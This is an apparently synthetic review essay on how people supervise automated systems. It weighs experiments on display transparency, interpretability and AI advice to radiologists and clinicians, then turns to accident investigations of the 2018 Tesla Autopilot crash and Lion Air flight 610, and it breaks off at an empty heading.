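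The result looks weaker for the robot questions alone. When Qu and colleagues analysed these separately, the benefit of the glasses for perception just missed significance (p = 0.065), and only one of the three perception questions showed a clear difference. When asked where the robot was at the first freeze, 13 of the 15 people with glasses answered correctly, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. The p-value for this question is 0.02, but multiplying it by three, the simplest correction for testing three questions, raises it to 0.06.

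None of the nine questions about the surroundings showed a significant difference between phone users and glasses users, but the groups were too small to rule out large differences. If 7 phone users (47%) and 12 glasses users (80%) had answered a question correctly, the same test would not have found the difference significant. The model that pools all nine questions can detect smaller effects, but it could still have missed one large enough to matter in a collapsed building.

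### Where people looked

The eye tracking, which worked for 28 of the participants, makes the lack of improvement more credible. Phone users spent 64.7% of their fixation time (the time when their eyes rested on something) looking at the phone. People with glasses spent 35.0% on the small map and another 28.3% on the graphics drawn over the room. Both groups spent almost the same share on the physical surroundings, 29.8% with glasses and 29.4% with phones.

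The glasses therefore freed people from looking at a map, but they spent nearly all the time saved looking at the overlaid graphics. Someone looking at a bright arrow may not notice the floor or wall behind it, even though both are in the same line of sight. As Qu and colleagues describe the displays, neither marked the car or the passer-by. People had to look up and notice them, and those with glasses spent no more time doing that.

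They rated their attention as somewhat closer to the physical world than phone users did (p = 0.06), and were somewhat more confident that they would notice unexpected changes (p = 0.09). Neither difference is quite significant, but both fit the pattern in Endsley's meta-analysis, since people felt more aware of their surroundings without scoring better on questions about them.

Qu and colleagues also tried to explain why people with glasses knew better where the robot was. Their eyes moved faster between targets, and faster eye movements went with correct answers. The researchers conclude that eye speed fully explains the benefit, but in their analysis it accounts for only 0.138 of a total effect of 0.428, about a third. The remaining 0.289 was not significant, but a study of 28 people is too small to show that it is zero. The researchers also did not control how fast participants moved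 their eyes, so some other difference between people could have produced both the faster eye movements and the correct answers.

Another limit of the experiment is that two of the robot questions may have left little room for a better display to help. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the question at the second freeze was easy and that participants could hear the robot nearby at the third. A more important limit is that the robot was a partner rather than a recommender, finding tables that participants had no reason to reject. The questions covered its position, movement and next destination, but not how old its data were, how often it was wrong or why it had chosen a table.

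The only question on which answers clearly improved was about the robot's position, and it is also the hardest to classify. The robot's position is part of a machine's current state, but it is also a fact about a large object in the room, like the position of the car. Someone could reasonably count it as situation understanding. The experiment would then show that a display can improve awareness of one object in a room without improving awareness of others, which is less surprising.

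### What the machine is doing, why, and what it expects

A larger group of experiments began with a 2014 model for designing displays by Jessie Chen and colleagues. Their later review, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), explains that the model applies Endsley's three levels to the machine's decisions, much as Sanneman and Shah's scheme for explanations does. Under the model, a display should convey the machine's current state, goals and plans, then its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account, and finally its predictions and their uncertainty.

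One experiment in the review used freeze-probe questions. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while they kept track of a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Each person worked with four displays. The simplest showed the robot's state, goal, resources and view of its surroundings. The second added the main reason for the robot's action, the third added its predictions, and the fourth added its uncertainty.

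When the display included predictions, people understood the robot's reasons better than when it included only reasons, and they predicted its future state better than with either plainer display. Their perception of its current state did not change, and adding information about uncertainty did not help further. The augmented-reality glasses had almost the opposite effect, since they helped people perceive the robot's current state but not predict its future state. System understanding seems to have parts that can improve separately. The review reports no matching questions about the virtual environment, so it does not show whether people who understood the robot better knew more or less about the threats around them.

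The other experiments in the review measured decisions. In two of them, a program called RoboLeader recommended route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles. One group of participants received only the recommendation. A second group also received a reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third group received the recommendation, the reason, and the age of the report it was based on, such as one hour.

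When participants knew nothing about the alternative route, the reason made them less likely to accept recommendations uncritically and improved their choices. Adding the age of the report removed this benefit, and people did about as badly as those given no reason. Supervisors should know how old their data are, but this result suggests that more system information does not always improve supervision. The review's explanation is that the age was ambiguous. Fog reported an hour ago might have cleared or thickened, and participants who did not know how fast fog changes could do little with the number. To use the age of a reading, a person also needs knowledge of the world, specifically how quickly the measured condition can change.

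When participants had information about both routes, the reasons no longer helped in general, though people who described themselves as less prone to complacency did better with them than those who described themselves as more prone to it. The odds calculation would predict roughly this loss of benefit, because a machine's reasons are less useful to someone who already knows the situation. However, the comparison is between two separate experiments. Each reason also described the road, so a participant who read "dense fog ahead" learned about both the machine and the road conditions.

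In a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, a different program suggested plans for unmanned vehicles defending a military base, and college students had to accept good plans and reject bad ones. The National Academies committee quotes the results. Showing the students the program's reasons raised correct acceptance by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding its predictions and uncertainty raised correct acceptance by only another 2% but correct rejection by another 14%, so this information was most useful for catching the program's errors. In a later version, participants again performed best with the fullest display but took longer to respond.

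These results are more useful to a hospital than a high score on a quiz about the software, because supervisors are there to catch errors. But the results do not show what the participants understood. A student might have rejected a bad plan because the display showed that the program had low confidence, or because the program's reasons helped the student notice something on the map that made the plan unsuitable.

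### Why better decisions are weak evidence of better understanding

Inferring understanding from performance would be safer if the two were closely linked. Endsley reported a strong link in a separate meta-analysis, with a mean correlation of 0.46. But Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, found that Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were significant or nearly so. When they included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the same papers, the mean fell to 0.29.

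Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 21% for a correlation of 0.46 and about 8% for 0.29. Awareness and performance are related, but many people perform badly despite good awareness or well despite poor awareness. A display may improve decisions by improving understanding or by making the right button easier to find.

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed the experiments on Chen's model and found them unconvincing. Three of the main studies reported no measure of situation awareness. The squad-robot research reported small effects, and a later experiment, in which people supervised a robot following a path, found none. Displays that supposedly represented the same level of the model also contained different information, so it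 is hard to say what any of the experiments tested. The evidence for better performance and trust was stronger but also inconsistent.

### Ships

Ship navigation is a closer parallel to a hospital alert, because the supervisor has to judge whether a machine has assessed a situation correctly. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They created 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four displays with different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the team had first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information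 they needed, and developed the displays in workshops with five navigators.

The more detailed displays improved awareness without increasing mental workload. Navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included its reasoning, and this delay could matter when another ship is close ahead.

Complex traffic reduced awareness overall, but the fuller displays removed this effect for comprehension of the system's reasoning. Without those displays, a more difficult situation also made the system harder to understand. The same cause can therefore impair two different kinds of understanding, either because a busy navigator has less attention for both or because the system has more ships to reason about. The reported gain in comprehension of the system does not show that navigators also became better at judging the traffic for themselves, and a display of the system's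 inputs would itself show them information about the other ships.

*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result with a similar kind of system. Added layers of information did not improve awareness evenly across Endsley's levels, and participants tended to become passive in their decisions. Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate events, but preferring a display does not necessarily mean supervising better with it.

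### Nuclear control rooms

Most of these experiments used simplified tasks, and several used students. By contrast, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested licensed crews in full-scale simulators of nuclear power plants. In two experiments, they made visible the automation that controls individual parts of the plant, such as the interlocks that block unsafe actions, and crews performed better. In another experiment, software carried out whole procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing, but the displays did not improve performance.

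The reported benefit is in performance, so it does not show whether crews had come to understand the automation, the plant or both. The difference may be due to where the information appeared. An operator who sees that an interlock is holding a valve shut learns about the automation and the valve at once, while consulting a separate display about the software may require looking away from the plant. The experiments did not test this explanation in isolation, and the two kinds of automation differed in other ways.

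Some evidence suggests that giving operators more information about the automation can leave them with less attention for the plant. Skraaning and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment in a nuclear simulator in which such information overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks.

### From group averages to individuals

Of these experiments, only the one with the augmented-reality glasses directly tested whether a display affected knowledge of a machine and knowledge of its surroundings differently. It modestly supports the claim that improving one does not necessarily improve the other. For stronger support, a researcher would have to choose in advance the smallest improvement in situation understanding that would matter, then test enough people to show that any real improvement was smaller than that.

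Group averages cannot show whether a person can have one kind of understanding without the other. Suppose ten supervisors average five correct answers out of nine about the machine and five out of nine about the world. Each of them might have scored five on both. Or half might have scored eight on the machine and two on the world, and the other half the reverse. Only in the second case do some people understand one and not the other.

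The correlation between people's two scores would distinguish these groups, but few experimenters report it. Qu and colleagues could have calculated it from their data, but they modeled each participant as having one general level of accuracy for all 18 questions. This allows some people to be better than others but assumes that the same people are better at both kinds of question.

Even a published correlation would need to be interpreted carefully, because a score based on nine questions is partly luck. Reliability measures how consistent a score is, from 0 for pure chance to 1 for no chance. The correlation a researcher can expect to observe is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both scores had a reliability of 0.5, two kinds of understanding that were perfectly correlated would show a correlation of only 0.5. A researcher who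 ignored this would conclude that many people had one kind of understanding without the other, when the low correlation was due to too few questions.

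## Experiments that gave people one kind of information and not the other

Researchers can control what supervisors know instead of asking them about it. They randomly choose some participants to receive extra information about the machine or about the case, then compare the groups' decisions. A good decision is still weak evidence of understanding. But if one group knows more about the machine and catches fewer of its errors, that knowledge was not enough to supervise it well.

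### Apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited from a website for small paid tasks. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a statistical model, which multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and added the results.

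The main experiment had a two-by-two design. Some participants had a model that used two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others had one that used eight. In each group, some saw the model's formula and the rest saw only its predicted price. Everyone saw all eight features of every apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for almost all the apartments. The groups therefore differed only in what they learned about the model.

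The researchers measured how well people understood the model by asking them to guess its prediction before seeing it. Someone who guesses $1.2 million when the model predicts $1.5 million has a simulation error of $300,000. A small error suggests that the person understands how the model makes its predictions, but someone could guess every prediction correctly and still not know how often the model is right.

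People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output much better than the others. Their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary) lower in the first experiment and 1.0 lower in the second. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than those who saw no formula, so showing people how the model worked helped them understand it only when the formula was simple.

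The researchers then tested whether people could tell when the model was wrong. The two-feature formula was $350,000 for each bathroom plus $1,000 for each square foot, minus $260,000. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, this gives about $1.5 million. Few buyers would pay an extra $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment, so a sensible estimate would be well below the model's. The apartment had no true sale price, so the researchers measured how far each person's estimate differed from the model's.

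In the first two experiments, people who saw a formula corrected this error less than people who did not. The table compares only the groups that differed in whether they saw a formula. It gives the difference between them for the same apartment in all four experiments, in standard deviations calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | People compared | What they did before their final estimate | How much less people with a formula corrected the price | p |
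|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998 | Guessed the model's prediction, then saw it | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| 2 (prices cut to a tenth) | 598 | Guessed the model's prediction, then saw it | 0.34 | below 0.001 |
| 3 | 802 | Priced every apartment before learning of the model | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 4, no message | 397 | Saw the model's prediction | 0.37 | below 0.001 |
| 4, with message | 403 | Saw the prediction and a message about the odd layout | 0.00 | 0.996 |

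Even the largest of these gaps is modest. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one without the formula would make the larger correction about 60% of the time. The gap also depended on how unusual the apartment was. The first two experiments included a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. For that apartment, people with and without a formula did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction. Both groups estimated its price less accurately than people who had no model, although the model helped with ordinary apartments.

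### Why seeing the formula made things worse

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is information overload, since a screen full of numbers about the model may distract people from the apartment. The other is anchoring, in which a number already in view influences a person's estimate. In the first two experiments, people made their final estimate with their own guess at the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who knew the two-feature formula had guessed high, because they could work out what it would predict. Those who had not seen a formula tended to assume that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed low. They were wrong about the model, but the low guess may have led them to a more reasonable final estimate.

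In the third experiment, people priced all twelve apartments before they learned that a model would help them, and could then revise their prices. The gap disappeared, and people with a formula corrected the model better than those in the earlier experiments. Pricing an apartment unaided may make people look at it properly. That would support one remedy Sterz and colleagues describe, which is to withhold a machine's output until the supervisor has reached a judgement. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to price the apartments first. They compared separate experiments, and the third also had a shorter training phase and left a different number on the screen.

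The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model and dropped the simulation step, so people had no earlier guess to anchor on. Those with the formula still corrected the model less, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation. Half of the participants also saw a message in red beside each odd apartment, stating that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take this into account. In this group, the gap vanished for the apartment in the table. For a second invented apartment, which had three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, the gap fell from 0.35 to 0.17 and was no longer significant.

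A rough comparison of the gaps with and without the message, again calculated from the published statistics, gives fairly good evidence that the message reduced the disadvantage for the first apartment (p ≈ 0.01) but only weak evidence for the second (p ≈ 0.2). The message clearly helped people in general, since it increased corrections for both apartments by about a third of a standard deviation.

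The message contained no new facts, because the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms were already on the screen. It drew attention to the case and included no information about the machine. This supports the claim that the two requirements are separate, because people who probably had a better understanding of the machine supervised it worse until they saw a message about the apartment's odd layout. Their understanding of the machine is uncertain because the fourth experiment did not measure how well they could simulate its predictions. The researchers also did not ask whether people had noticed the layout, so what people understood about the apartment is inferred from their prices.

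### What these participants cannot show about trained supervisors

The participants earned a flat fee of $2.50 or less, had seen the model price only a few apartments before the test began, and needed no knowledge of property. A nurse might notice a strange combination of symptoms that a layperson would miss, so a display of how the software works might distract her less. She can also go and look at the patient, whereas these participants had only eight facts about each apartment and the model's prediction.

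Trained supervisors may also use the same software for months, which gives them time to learn where it fails. The researchers did this with the formula. They designed the odd apartments by noticing how much weight it gave to bathrooms, and they write that this would have been harder with a model whose workings they could not see. Knowing how a machine works may therefore help someone who studies it in advance, even if showing the details during a decision distracts people.

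Simulation may also miss some of what people learn. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, asked online participants to guess whether a model would label hotel reviews as fake or genuine. People who had seen how much weight the model gave to each word guessed correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who had not and about 50% for random guessing. But when they edited reviews to make the model less confident in its label, they reduced its confidence by 8.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the others. They had learned which words mattered but had barely learned to predict the label. A nurse might similarly know that a low blood pressure reading raises a risk score without being able to say what the score will be.

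### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Radiologists are trained to do the task they supervise. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 of them to read chest X-rays from past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologist saw the X-ray alone, with an AI system's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI system, CheXpert, used only the X-ray, so the history gave radiologists information that CheXpert did not have.

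Most of the radiologists (159) read different patients in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the earlier predictions. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it. The researchers could use the last two groups to see how a radiologist's judgement of the same patient changed when the AI's prediction was available.

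For each possible abnormality, the radiologist estimated the probability that it was present and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad categories, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the standard. A radiologist who gives a probability of 30% for something the specialists judged to be present has an error of 0.7. The average error was 0.22.

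The clinical history reduced the average error of about 0.22 by 4.0%, or less than 0.01. This improvement is statistically significant but small. The specialists who set the standard had also seen the history, so part of the gain may reflect closer agreement between people who had the same information.

The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, even though the AI, CheXpert, was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing the predictions brought the radiologists' own probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's, so they were not ignoring it. The predictions improved accuracy when they put the probability of an abnormality close to zero but lowered accuracy when they fell in the middle of the range, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

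Agarwal and colleagues found no significant evidence that the AI was more useful to radiologists who had the patient's history. It should have been if knowing more about the patient helped them use the AI better. The result is consistent with separate requirements, but it tests only part of the claim, because seeing the AI's predictions is not the same as knowing how the AI works, and all the radiologists had the same training on the system.

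### Two errors in using the AI's predictions

To find out why the predictions did not help, the researchers used a version of the odds calculation with two adjustable weights:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

This calculation is correct if both weights are 1 and the likelihood ratio accounts for what the radiologist already knows. In the version that fitted the data best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. A nurse who used these weights for an alert with a likelihood ratio of 19 would go from a 30% chance of deterioration to about 50%, when the correct answer is 89%.

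Automation neglect alone would make the AI less useful but not harmful, because adjusting a judgment too little in the right direction still improves it. The other error can do harm. Radiologists behaved as if the AI's prediction were independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray, so they in effect counted the same evidence twice.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 50% chance that the patient has it, and the AI then predicts 30%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence will go above 50%, because 30% is higher than the usual 10%. But the AI's prediction already takes the shadow into account, so a figure of only 30% may be a reason to go below 50%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the prediction as independent evidence would move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong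 direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those assessments, seeing the AI's prediction increased the average error by 0.042.

The researchers inferred both errors from the radiologists' answers by comparing three mathematical descriptions of how people revise their probabilities, an analysis they had not registered in advance. The analysis does not show whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of the AI, and only the second would clearly be a failure of system understanding.

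The radiologists had learned that the AI used only the X-ray, seen 50 examples of its output and passed a comprehension test. If they still treated its predictions as independent of their own, their knowledge resembles the inert knowledge of the pilots Sarter and Woods studied, who could recite what they knew but did not use it. More facts about the AI might not have helped the radiologists, but practice in combining its predictions with their own might have.

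The researchers conclude that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who uses the AI. That conclusion depends on radiologists continuing to make these errors. The researchers calculate that if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who uses the AI.

### Doctors who received faulty advice

The errors came from CheXpert itself, so Agarwal and colleagues could not choose which ones the radiologists faced. Other researchers have deliberately put errors into the advice. In an early trial of this kind, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave hospital clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist,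 226 clinicians received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions without them.

Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians Struggle to Spot Biases in AI Diagnostic Model Despite Explanatory Data* reports that the ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. A deliberately biased model significantly reduced accuracy, and the image-based explanations did not help clinicians recognise the bias. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand the explanation too. Someone who sees which part of an X-ray influenced a prediction still has to work out whether it should have.

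That trial tested an image model from before doctors commonly used language models for advice, but more recent trials have used chatbots. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports one such trial, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* gives the details. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received sound suggestions, and the other received suggestions with planted serious errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the faulty suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

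General training in AI therefore did not fully protect these doctors. Because all of them had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. A course can teach doctors that chatbots make mistakes but not help them tell which answers are wrong.

Expertise in the task offers some protection against a system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This partly supports the view of Sterz and colleagues that domain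 expertise helps people catch a system's errors, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

### Citations that made wrong answers convincing

Medical chatbots increasingly cite sources for their answers, which lets a doctor check the rationale. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 dermatology doctors and a chatbot called CORA. The doctors answered each question alone, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own answer. The researchers did not plant any of CORA's errors.

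Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When doctors started with a wrong answer and CORA's was right, they switched to CORA's 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34.0% of the time if they thought none did. When the doctors were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did.

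These last numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers seemed well supported. An especially plausible wrong answer may both seem better sourced and persuade more doctors, regardless of any effect the sources have. It was also reasonable for doctors to give the sources some weight. Among the 192 questions that three doctors rated, a majority judged CORA's answer supported in about 85% of the cases where it was right and 46% where it was wrong. Apparent support is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct (a likelihood ratio of about 1.9).

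### When extra information did help

Some researchers have found clear benefits from explanations. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 real cases from a medical journal. One group had no help. The language model GPT-4 gave the others either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group given step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group with no help, and 7.2 points more accurate than the group given little or no explanation.

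The results for wrong diagnoses do not clearly support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps doctors find and correct errors. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning. With little or no explanation, they followed 25.0% or 30.6% of wrong diagnoses, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. Radiologists given ranked lists did much worse, following the top suggestion in 63.3% to 80.0% of the cases where it was wrong.

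The step-by-step reasoning may instead have helped radiologists accept correct advice. GPT-4 was also right somewhat more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%). The advantage for radiologists remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference. It was not significant when they looked only at cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong, but this left fewer cases in which the format could matter.

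If the advice in an experiment is always right, a benefit from explanations is also weak evidence that they help people catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports that explanations improved accuracy, but the researchers included only correct advice, so anything that made people more willing to agree with the machine would have produced the same result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

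A trial of traffic-light warnings provides better evidence on error detection. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with training in AI six cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT, whose advice contained planted errors in three of them. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

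The score covers all six cases, so it does not by itself show how many more of the planted errors the doctors caught. The doctors received the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. It also does not show that the doctors came to understand ChatGPT or the patients better. A red light may have prompted them to re-examine the case, or they may have trusted the other models more. In practice they would then need to know when the traffic light was unreliable, for instance when all the models made the same mistake.

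Unlike a formula or an image-based explanation, the traffic light gives the supervisor a reason to doubt a particular answer. The message about odd apartments did something similar by pointing out what was unusual about an apartment. Mercado's students also rejected more bad plans when the display included the program's predictions and its uncertainty. By contrast, a formula that is the same for every apartment leaves the supervisor to work out when it will fail.

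Even a cue that is specific to the case helps people catch errors only if it usually looks different when the machine is wrong. CORA's citations were specific, but they were a poor warning because CORA could often cite a source that seemed to support a wrong answer. However, doctors whose own answer was correct almost always kept it when they saw no support in the citations.

The doctors in these trials read written cases instead of supervising software at work, so they could not examine a patient again, and their mistakes harmed no one. Errors were unusually common, at 12 in the last 40 mammograms and three in the six ChatGPT cases. A supervisor whose software is rarely wrong has fewer chances to learn what its errors look like and may check less carefully. But a doctor who uses the same tool for a year may learn its weaknesses better than anyone could in six cases. The trials therefore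 show that trained people can miss a machine's errors even when they have explanations, but not how often this happens at work.

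## Accident investigations: a car, an airliner and two air defence systems

Accident investigators, unlike the researchers who ran these trials, study people using their regular equipment, whose mistakes could cause real harm. Nobody paused the task to ask these people what they understood, so investigators have to work it out afterwards from recorders, messages, training records and, where anyone survived, interviews.

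### The driver who had complained about the fault

On 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer was driving to work through Mountain View, California, in a Tesla with Autopilot on. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic, but the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Near a left-hand exit, Autopilot steered the car out of its lane and into the paved triangle between the exit and the highway. The car stopped detecting the vehicle it had been following, sped up, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 miles per hour. The driver did not brake or steer before the crash, and died in hospital.

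Four days before the crash, the driver texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning" at the same exit, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). The car's log contains two similar swerves, on 27 February and 19 March, and each time he steered back within two seconds. The log did not include locations, so the investigators inferred them from his usual route and timetable. The car received new software on 12 March, so he had apparently seen the fault both before and after the update.

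The driver's text message is unusually good evidence of what he understood about the system, because he wrote it before the crash and nobody had to infer his knowledge from the outcome. He knew where the car was likely to steer left, although he did not know why, and the investigators never found the exact reason either.

The evidence that he was not watching the road is less direct. A game was open in the foreground on his phone when the car crashed. Over the previous eleven and a half minutes, the phone had used about 204 kilobytes of data a minute, roughly what an online game needs. The investigators could not tell whether he was holding the phone. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds, but its sensor measures only turning force and can miss a hand resting on it. Still, he did not react as the car travelled more than 500 feet through the triangle, in clear weather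 and with nothing hiding the barrier. The NTSB concluded that the game had most likely distracted him.

The driver took this stretch several times a week, so he knew the road as well as he knew the car's fault. But in the last six seconds he apparently noticed neither the barrier nor the car's change of direction. Endsley distinguishes a mental model from current awareness. He had good lasting knowledge of both the situation (the road) and the system (the car), but current awareness of neither. If he had looked up, he would have become aware of both, and if he had then reacted as quickly as he had on the earlier mornings, he would have had about 375 feet left in which to steer away.

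The NTSB included the driver's overreliance on Autopilot in its probable cause, which seems odd because he had complained about it. He may have trusted it on the rest of the route and not noticed that he had reached the place where it swerved. Or his earlier corrections may have persuaded him that he could always correct the swerve in time. The game was also active on his phone at 9:03 on 19 March, during a commute in which he did correct a swerve, but this is too little evidence to decide between the two explanations.

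### Two crews with the same faulty sensor

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed soon after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, traces the events to a sensor on the left side of the aircraft that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. When this angle is large, an automatic function called MCAS lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS works only when a pilot is flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. The false reading made it push the nose down repeatedly.

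The captain could feel the nose dropping. MCAS activated 21 times in just over five minutes, and each time the crew raised the nose again with the electric trim switch, which also moves the stabiliser. They were less sure of their speed and altitude, because the captain's instruments and the first officer's disagreed. The first officer asked the air traffic controller for both. The controller's radar system received its altitude reading from the aircraft, so the crew risked counting the same reading twice.

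Neither the manuals nor the training described MCAS, so the crew could not have known two facts that would have helped them: each use of the trim switch reset MCAS, which could then activate again five seconds later, and MCAS did not operate with the flaps extended. The flight recorder shows the long run of activations starting in the same second that the flaps became fully retracted. Leaving the flaps extended would have kept MCAS off, but the crew would have struggled to work that out from the aircraft's movements alone while a stall warning shook the captain's control column.

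The captain eventually handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much nose-up trim the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little. Soon he was pulling on the control column with 103 pounds of force, and the aircraft was still descending. The captain had learned by flying the aircraft how to keep it level, but the first officer, who had been reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed, had not. The KNKT could not determine why the captain said nothing. It also found that the first officer's training records mentioned earlier difficulties with handling the aircraft, so the crew had weaknesses besides not knowing about MCAS.

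The evening before, another crew had flown the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor and landed safely. Their captain gave control to the first officer, then compared both pilots' displays with a standby instrument and confirmed that his own were wrong. After the stabiliser had moved by itself three times, he treated it as a runaway stabiliser, a known emergency, and stopped the movement with two switches that cut off the stabiliser's electric motor. When he reconnected the motor a few minutes later, the movement returned almost at once, so he cut the motor off again for the rest of the flight.

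This captain had no description of MCAS either. In his report he blamed the speed trim system, an older function that Boeing had extended to create MCAS, and suspected that a difference in speed readings had triggered it. His explanation was only partly right, but he knew how to stop the movement. System understanding can be good enough for a particular emergency even when the supervisor is wrong about why the machine acted. The crew were also slow to reach this understanding, and the KNKT calculates that they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem.

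The two crews differed in more than what they understood. Before take-off, the earlier captain talked to an engineer about the sensor, which mechanics had just replaced. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The later crew knew less partly because the earlier captain recorded the disagreeing instruments in the maintenance log, but not the stall warning, the moving stabiliser or the switches he had used. The cockpit recording of flight 610 contains no discussion even of the problems he did record.

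Finding the right switches may not be enough. In March 2019, the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX faced a similar sensor fault. According to the preliminary findings that the KNKT summarises, they moved the same switches but then could not adjust the stabiliser by hand. The aircraft crashed. The crew apparently understood what they had to stop, but lacked the control that Gaube and colleagues list alongside understanding.

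### The airliner that was climbing

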